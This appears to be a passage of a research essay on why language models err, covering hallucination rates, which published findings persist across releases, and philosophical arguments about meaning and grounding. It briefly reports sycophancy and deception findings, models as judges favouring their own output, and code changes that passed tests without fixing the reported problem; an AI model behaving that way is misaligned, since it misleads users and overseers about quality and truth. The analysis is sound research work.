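Scala's compiler rejects an unknown function before the program runs, while Python usually raises an error only when it reaches the line. If the availability of such mechanical checks determined the error rate, models should make fewer errors in Scala. But Python is far more common in public code, so models have seen its packages and functions more often. Fan and colleagues likewise suggest that models hallucinate more when the knowledge is rare.

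The language comparison has a weakness, though. Some prompts require five libraries that do a specific job. Python may have dozens of them and Elixir only two, in which case a model that lists five for Elixir must invent some. A question with fewer right answers is harder even if each of those answers appeared many times in the training data.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues controlled the form of the question more tightly. They wrote 350 short questions in five subjects. In art and research, they used the same templates to ask about obscure real items, such as a painting shown by a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations, and invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often about the real ones. The subject seemed to make little difference.

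None of these questions required interpreting what somebody meant, so the errors must have another cause. The pattern resembles the false familiarity in the Karpathy example. It also means errors don't simply increase as a topic becomes rarer. They may be most common when a model has learned a little about the topic, and less common when it has learned nothing and identifies the topic as unfamiliar.

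### Knowledge scores by subject

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that penalises wrong answers, tests the same models in several fields. In the first version, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities. Grok 4 led in health and science, and GPT-5.1 led in business.

If models had one kind of ability for checkable subjects and another for the rest, we might expect different models to lead in software and the humanities. But comparing the leaders gives only weak evidence, because a ranking doesn't show how much each model's scores vary between subjects. Artificial Analysis publishes those scores as a chart with a separate colour scale for each subject, both in the original paper and for the current version, so readers can see which model does best in law but not whether it does worse in law than in software.

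Even the raw scores would be hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, so a subject's average partly reflects how its questions were selected. The software questions also test memory rather than programming. One asks which error JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete `super.prop`. Programmers can check such answers by running the code, but the models had no tools.

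### Which findings last

If situated understanding is especially hard for language models, failures that depend on it should also last longer than others as models improve. Queen and Zou collected 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and compared the line's value in September 2026 with the original effect.

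A finding counted as "expired" once the trend line fell to a fifth or less of the original effect. For example, a finding that a model fabricated 55% of its citations would expire once the trend line reached 11%. A finding can therefore expire while some models still show a strong effect.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts, fabricating citations |
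| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing package names, failing to follow instructions over several turns, some social biases |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the expired findings were about tasks that models failed at, while most of those that persisted or strengthened were about preferences and judgment. At first sight this supports the claim, since arithmetic and letter counting are easy to check and judgment is not.

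The details fit less well. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception expired, almost the same proportion as the five of nine about reasoning. One expired finding was that models leak private details when they summarise meetings. Avoiding this requires a sense of who should know what, which no compiler can check. Models' tendency to invent package names has only weakened, although a simple lookup can detect the fake names. Their tendency to pick some "random" numbers too often has grown stronger, although a short program can measure it and it has nothing to do with understanding a speaker.

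Three of the ten findings about models as judges or reviewers (30%) persisted or strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40 (20%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. A lasting preference also isn't necessarily a misunderstanding, since a model that gives its own essays higher marks may have understood every essay.

There is also a selection effect. Findings are often widely cited because the failure is striking, and developers have good reasons to fix well-known failures. Comparing equally well-known failures, half of them easy to check and half not, would be more informative.

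Queen and Zou's results also bear on the older studies in earlier sections, because most of the findings they tested had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Publication is also often slow. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analyzed 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the typical model was already 474 days old when the work appeared online.

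*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out, however, that a single new release can overturn a ranking of models, while a finding about students' trust or a hospital's way of working may stay useful for much longer. The exact rates in HalluHard will probably soon be out of date. The difference between common and rare programming languages might last longer, because new models still learn from text in which Python is much more common than Elixir.

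### Three variables that overlap

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the error rate can depend on whether a task needs situated understanding, whether a machine can check the output, and how common the necessary knowledge is in the training data. The table groups the earlier cases by these three properties. The frequencies given for training data are rough judgments, because developers seldom publish that data.

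| Case | Situated understanding needed | Mechanical check | Frequency in training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday of an obscure person | Little | Lookup, if a record exists | Rare | Models often guess |
| Citation for a narrow legal point | Little, to show that the case exists | Lookup | Rare | ChatGPT invented cases |
| Python package names | Little | Lookup | Mostly common | Newer models invented 3.6% to 5.0% |
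| Proof of a fixed statement in Lean | Little | Complete | Often new | Lean rejects invalid proofs |
| Irony in an English television comedy | Much | None | Common | Gemini 3.5 Flash beat native speakers |
| Taarof in English | Much | None | Rare | Models from 2024 missed most cases |
| Walking or driving to the car wash | Much | None | Familiar, but people rarely state it | Most models failed in early 2026 |
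| "What a typical customer spends" | Much | Tests share the misreading | Common | The wrong program passes |

Models make many errors on birthdays and few on irony, the opposite of what the claim predicts. They get birthdays wrong because the facts are rare, not because they are hard to interpret.

Irony and taarof both depend on how people speak to one another, but English-language text contains far more examples of irony. This suggests that frequency explains the difference in results, although the taarof study also used older models and had them write their own replies, which may also contribute.

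Frequency can't explain every error, though, because cars, car washes and the word "typical" are all familiar. In these cases the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it to the request. The shop is an invented example, but METR's reviewers found real software changes that passed the tests without fixing the reported problem.

Mechanical checks also make the results harder to interpret, because they can affect models both in training and in use. The models tested in HalluHard could not run their code, so checks during use can't explain their lower hallucination rates on coding, but practice with such checks during training might.

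### Separating the variables

Some studies in earlier sections changed one of these variables and held the others fairly steady. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts appeared in training, with no speaker or situation to interpret, and showed that rarity alone can cause errors.

Laban and colleagues changed only whether an instruction arrived whole or in pieces, and *Lost in the Request* changed only how direct the wording was. Performance fell in both studies. These results are the best evidence that errors concentrate where context matters, because neither rare facts nor a different grader can explain them. They show that models make more errors when they have to assemble or infer a request, but not that such errors are more common overall than errors about rare facts.

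To compare the effects, researchers would need to vary all three properties in one experiment. They could start with the online shop and write eight versions of the task:

- **Situated understanding:** the owner either asks for the median order or asks what a typical customer spends, after mentioning that a few huge wholesale orders distort the average.
- **Mechanical checks:** the agent either can run tests or can't. Someone who knows what the owner wants would have to write the tests, or they might repeat the agent's misreading.
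- **Frequency:** the program uses either a popular library or an obscure one that does the same job.

Both forms of the request contain enough information to find the right answer, so a missing fact can't explain a model's failure on the indirect one. Researchers would score every version by the share of final programs that give the right answer for a hidden set of orders. They would also have to answer clarifying questions instead of counting them as failures.

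If the indirect request causes more errors even with the popular library and no tests, the need for situated understanding increases errors by itself. If the extra errors appear only with the obscure library, the model may be able to interpret the request but struggle to do so while also recalling unfamiliar functions. If tests remove most of the other errors but leave the misreadings, misreadings will make up a larger share of the errors in the finished programs than in the first drafts.

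This design still doesn't account for differences in practice during training. Researchers could control for them by training copies of one model on equal numbers of direct and indirect requests, graded equally reliably, and then testing them on new kinds of work. If the gap between direct and indirect requests disappeared, unequal practice would be the most likely explanation. If it remained, researchers would have better reason to suspect a limit in how the model interprets what people mean. None of the studies described here has run this comparison.

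## What the failures show about understanding meaning

Even if an experiment like the online shop one found that indirect requests cause extra errors after equal practice, it would not settle whether the model had failed to understand the owner, because that depends on what understanding is. The best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning is a thought experiment about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020) used it in *Climbing towards NLU* to challenge researchers who described early language models as understanding text.

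### The octopus on the cable

In the story, A and B are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

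The octopus handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit the messages before it. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

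Bender and Koller define form as any observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i that people can use the expression to evoke. They define understanding as the process of getting from e to i. The intent is about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open.

Listeners start from an expression's conventional meaning, which is the same in every use, and combine it with what they know about the speaker and the situation. In one example, a host warns, "Never ask two China trips to the same party." "China trips" conventionally means journeys, so the listener needs situated understanding to work out that the host means people who have just come back from China.

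The argument has three premises:

- Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
- A language model learns only from form.
- Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the connection.

If all three are true, more text won't help. To support the last premise, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program's inputs and outputs. It would be absurd to expect it to run a program. Colleagues objected that public code includes tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests.

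This concession matters because the tests are text. A model that learns other patterns in code might also learn how tests relate to programs, without being specially designed to do so. How much a model can learn about the world from text is therefore partly an empirical question, which a definition of meaning cannot settle.

### Dictionaries and jockeys

The octopus example is a newer version of an older problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, because they could draw on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language.

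He proposed connecting a basic vocabulary to the senses. A learned detector would pick out the visual features that distinguish horses, and the system would attach the name "horse" to its output. The system could then define other words by combining grounded ones, for example "zebra" as a horse with stripes. Grounding here means connecting a word to a thing, not supporting a claim with a source. A page about horses from a search engine would not ground the word "horse" for a model in this sense, because the page is also text.

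Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate the problem for neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding and argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it is about.

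The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different difficulty, closer to the car wash example. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that a program with a few million facts would have common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus replies that the real problem was knowing which facts are relevant in a given situation. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998) gives the example of predicting a jockey's performance. The jockey's record is relevant, and the goldenrod growing by the track isn't, unless the jockey is allergic to it. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but would then need further rules about when that rule applies.

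Minsky suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that normally matter in each. But a program would first have to recognise that it was dealing with a birthday party, which would require another description, and so on. According to Dreyfus, researchers avoided this regress by building "micro-worlds" in which they had decided in advance what could be relevant.

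Dreyfus's critics thought he claimed too much. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as proof that none existed. Dreyfus accepted in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) that the failure of rule-based AI did not show that it was impossible.

His regress also applies most directly to explicit rules, which language models don't use to decide what is relevant. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) acknowledges that attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, appears to find relevant features without a regress, but still sides with Dreyfus, arguing that the model calculates relevance without caring about it. This differs from his original claim, which would lead us to expect mistakes about what matters, because a machine that cares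 about nothing could still get this right every time.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) draws on the same tradition to argue that hallucination is a structural result of imitating language without living in the world. But a lack of worldly experience cannot be the whole explanation, because hallucination rates vary greatly between models that all lack it, and changing the prompt can make the same model abstain far more often.

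### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning depends on a connection to something outside language. They point out that "justice" is meaningful although no object corresponds to it. "Postage stamp" seems easier to tie to objects, but we can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or scents that intelligent ants use as stamps. These would all be stamps because somebody pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered.

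According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. On this view, a model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has learned an important part of what "stamp" means.

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that text may contain enough information for a model to learn people's concepts. Those concepts shape what people write, so a model might be able to infer them from the writing, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered key features of how colours relate to one another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map representations learned from text onto those learned from images, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts.

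The octopus could therefore know a lot about coconuts but still might not be able to pick one out of a pile. Piantadosi and Hill accept this gap but think meaning comes in degrees. People used "water" meaningfully before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery enriched a concept they already had.

Piantadosi and Hill's examples are stronger evidence against the idea that meaning is reference than against Bender and Koller's definition, which is about intents. Someone can intend to communicate a thought about justice even if no object corresponds to the word. Piantadosi and Hill address intention separately, arguing that a model's output expresses internal states that have conceptual roles, and that some implicit planning is probable. Steering experiments have since supported the first claim, because changing those internal states, for example by swapping "Texas" features for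 "California" ones, changed the answer. Whether this amounts to intending to say something is still disputed.

### Reference borrowed from other people

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's training data are more than bare form. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

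Luke's word refers to Peano because other people used the name before him, in a chain that goes back to Peano. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. In both cases, what the word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, a view philosophers call externalism.

The words in a training corpus have such histories too. If a model learns from the sentence that Luke read and repeats it, the model's "Peano" may refer to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in sand would refer to nobody, because no history of use connects their trail to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models refer, since a speaker may need some implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models have one. But they warn against setting a higher standard for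 models than for children, who use words successfully without a clear idea of a speech community.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, a model that gives the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai has made a false claim about him, which is how people normally treat a hallucination. But this kind of reference requires so little that it cannot explain competence. Luke can refer to Peano and still be a very poor source of information about him. Bender and Koller's octopus might likewise refer to coconuts and still be unable to help with the catapult. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask whether a model's words have referents, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between form and meaning.

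### Images, tools and feedback

A simpler reply is that many current models don't learn only from form, because developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller say that a model could learn meaning from additional data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. So even if the octopus argument is entirely right about text, it doesn't show that today's assistants lack meaning.

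Coelho Mollo and Millière think feedback matters more than images or a body. According to Rhee's summary of their theory in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying this information. Training on human ratings can supply such a history because it changes the model according to how people judge its answers, but a camera alone does not guarantee one.

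In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have become more multimodal and that developers more often connect them to tools. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but rejects their solution, arguing that the problem remains unsolved.

Feedback could also explain an uneven pattern of errors. A program that runs a model's code and rewards the versions that pass provides the information that Bender and Koller withheld in their Java example. No program can determine what the shop owner meant by "typical". Bender and Koller's theory therefore predicts fewer errors in code that can be run than in interpreting requests. But more practice with code than with requests would produce the same pattern, so finding it would not confirm their theory of meaning.

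### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a stronger sceptical conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The meaning of context-sensitive words also depends on the speaker's intention. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old only if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age.

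They argue that models have no such intentions, even implicit ones, so nothing determines what their sentences mean. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, as they might for an ant's trail, and can still learn true things from it. Their reply to Mandelkern and Linzen is that, as the philosopher Saul Kripke held, borrowing a name's reference requires an intention to use the name as other people do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

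The technical part of their case is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the initial vector, but later layers update it using the surrounding words. That is why a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, in Rhee's example.

They have another argument that doesn't depend on this point. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and text statistics as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that its training cannot have been sensitive to meaning. Conceptual role theory gives a reason to doubt that the statistics could match, because people would write different things around "bat" if it meant "teapot". The dispute is therefore over whether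 meanings can change while all the patterns of use in text stay fixed.

Rhee takes an intermediate position, suggesting that models may inherit a derivative form of reference from human practice through text, without human understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Yildirim and Paul, who credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Researchers were already divided before ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

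### When an error shows a limit

Some sceptics use errors as evidence that models don't understand meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model can give a true answer on one occasion and a hallucination on another, and that context doesn't explain the difference. But people also make mistakes about things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They correct themselves once somebody points out the name. Patients who confabulate can also say false things about their past while understanding every word.

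Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Distraction, limited memory and a misleading question can spoil a performance. But someone could use this distinction to dismiss any failure as a bad performance, so to credit a model with competence, we need to identify conditions in which it succeeds.

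Errors are better evidence of a limit in understanding if they affect a whole class of cases that require the same ability, and if they persist when researchers reword the question or supply missing context. Several failures from earlier sections meet only some of these conditions.

| Failure | Is it systematic? | Does rewording matter? | Does help repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to walk to the car wash | Only 5 of 53 models were consistently right | A longer distance made six of seven open models favour driving | In a related test, models could often supply the missing common sense when asked about the obstacle |
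| Denying that users hold the false beliefs they state | Models did much worse on false beliefs than on true ones | The gap varied widely with the verb | An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy from 48% to 81% |
| Missing taarof in English | All five models missed most cases | DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69% in Persian | Twelve examples raised Llama 3's score by 20 points |
| Losing track of an instruction given in pieces | Every model did worse on every task | Splitting the text within one message did little harm | Restating everything at the end still left GPT-4o 14 points short |

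The divided instructions come closest to meeting all three conditions. But GPT-4o could interpret the same pieces in a single message, so the difficulty came from the earlier conversation and not from the meaning of the instruction. Wrong answers about birthdays show even less about understanding meaning, because a person who doesn't know the date still understands the question.

The car wash example is more revealing, but the context supplied there is different in kind. A doctor who learns that a headache came on suddenly has gained a fact about the patient. Telling a model that the car must be at the car wash gives it no new fact about the user's situation. The hint only identifies which piece of common knowledge matters, a step Dreyfus thought would be difficult for machines. A correct answer after the hint shows that the model can use that knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model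 could have identified it as relevant without help.

The car wash failure therefore fits Dreyfus's diagnosis better than Bender and Koller's. The models that failed had the relevant knowledge but didn't treat it as decisive. This does not seem to be a fixed limit of language models, however. In the paired prompts about hidden requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes only by acting on requirements that weren't there, so its judgment of relevance was good but not as good as people's.

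### The same standard for success

Correct answers also need checking, because a model can reach them by relying on superficial clues. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, an early language model, scored impressively on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, because it had relied on words that happened to occur with the right answers. On another test, BERT scored well below chance when the words shared by two sentences suggested the wrong answer.

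Newer models can also succeed for the wrong reason. Two of them correctly inferred "not all" even when researchers removed the sentence containing "some". Success is therefore better evidence of understanding if it extends across many cases, holds when the prompt is reworded, and disappears when researchers remove the information the answer should depend on. The paired prompts meet this last condition because they change whether a requirement applies while keeping the rest of the wording almost the same.

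In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) argues that researchers should accept the title's claim. The paper cites work in which a model passed the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller could reply that the judge may be reading meaning into the machine's words, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!" Running a program avoids this problem, because a computer executes the code as written, whatever its author intended. If a model's new code passes varied tests that the model has not seen, that is good evidence that it has learned the connection between programs and their behaviour, which Bender and Koller count as the meaning of code. It is weaker evidence that the model understands what people mean, as the online shop example illustrates.

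### Predictions since 2020

Bender and Koller made some claims that can be checked. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and one of its replies was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and its answers included seven, six and ten, but never eight. They argued that this arithmetic problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

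That prediction soon failed. By 2022, Piantadosi and Hill could cite language models that solved complex quantitative problems. Other failures, such as miscounting letters and fabricating citations, have since become rare in the best models. The problems that models still get wrong, such as the car wash question, are usually subtler than adding three and five.

The leading sceptics have mostly restated their position. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He suggests that biases inherent in language at a very large scale help to explain them, but maintains that the model lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to things. Lupyan quotes a 2025 work in which Bender and Alex Hanna still hold that models "only manipulate the form of language".

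Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they said their argument would then imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

This response is consistent, because a theory of meaning need not change whenever a machine performs well. But it makes errors much weaker evidence. If perfect translation would not show that a model understands, a bad answer about a bear is little evidence that it doesn't. Sceptics who rely on errors need to say in advance which successes would change their minds, and people who rely on successes should say which failures would change theirs.

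Dreyfus's idea is easier to test this way. If models have a general difficulty with relevance, they should keep failing on new problems with unstated requirements even after developers have fixed the famous ones. Researchers could write such problems after a model's training has finished, include versions in which the requirement doesn't apply, and compare the model's answers with those of people who see the same wording. They could also study the model's internal representations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Ellie Pavlick's view that we should use such studies, and not thought experiments alone, to settle whether models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.
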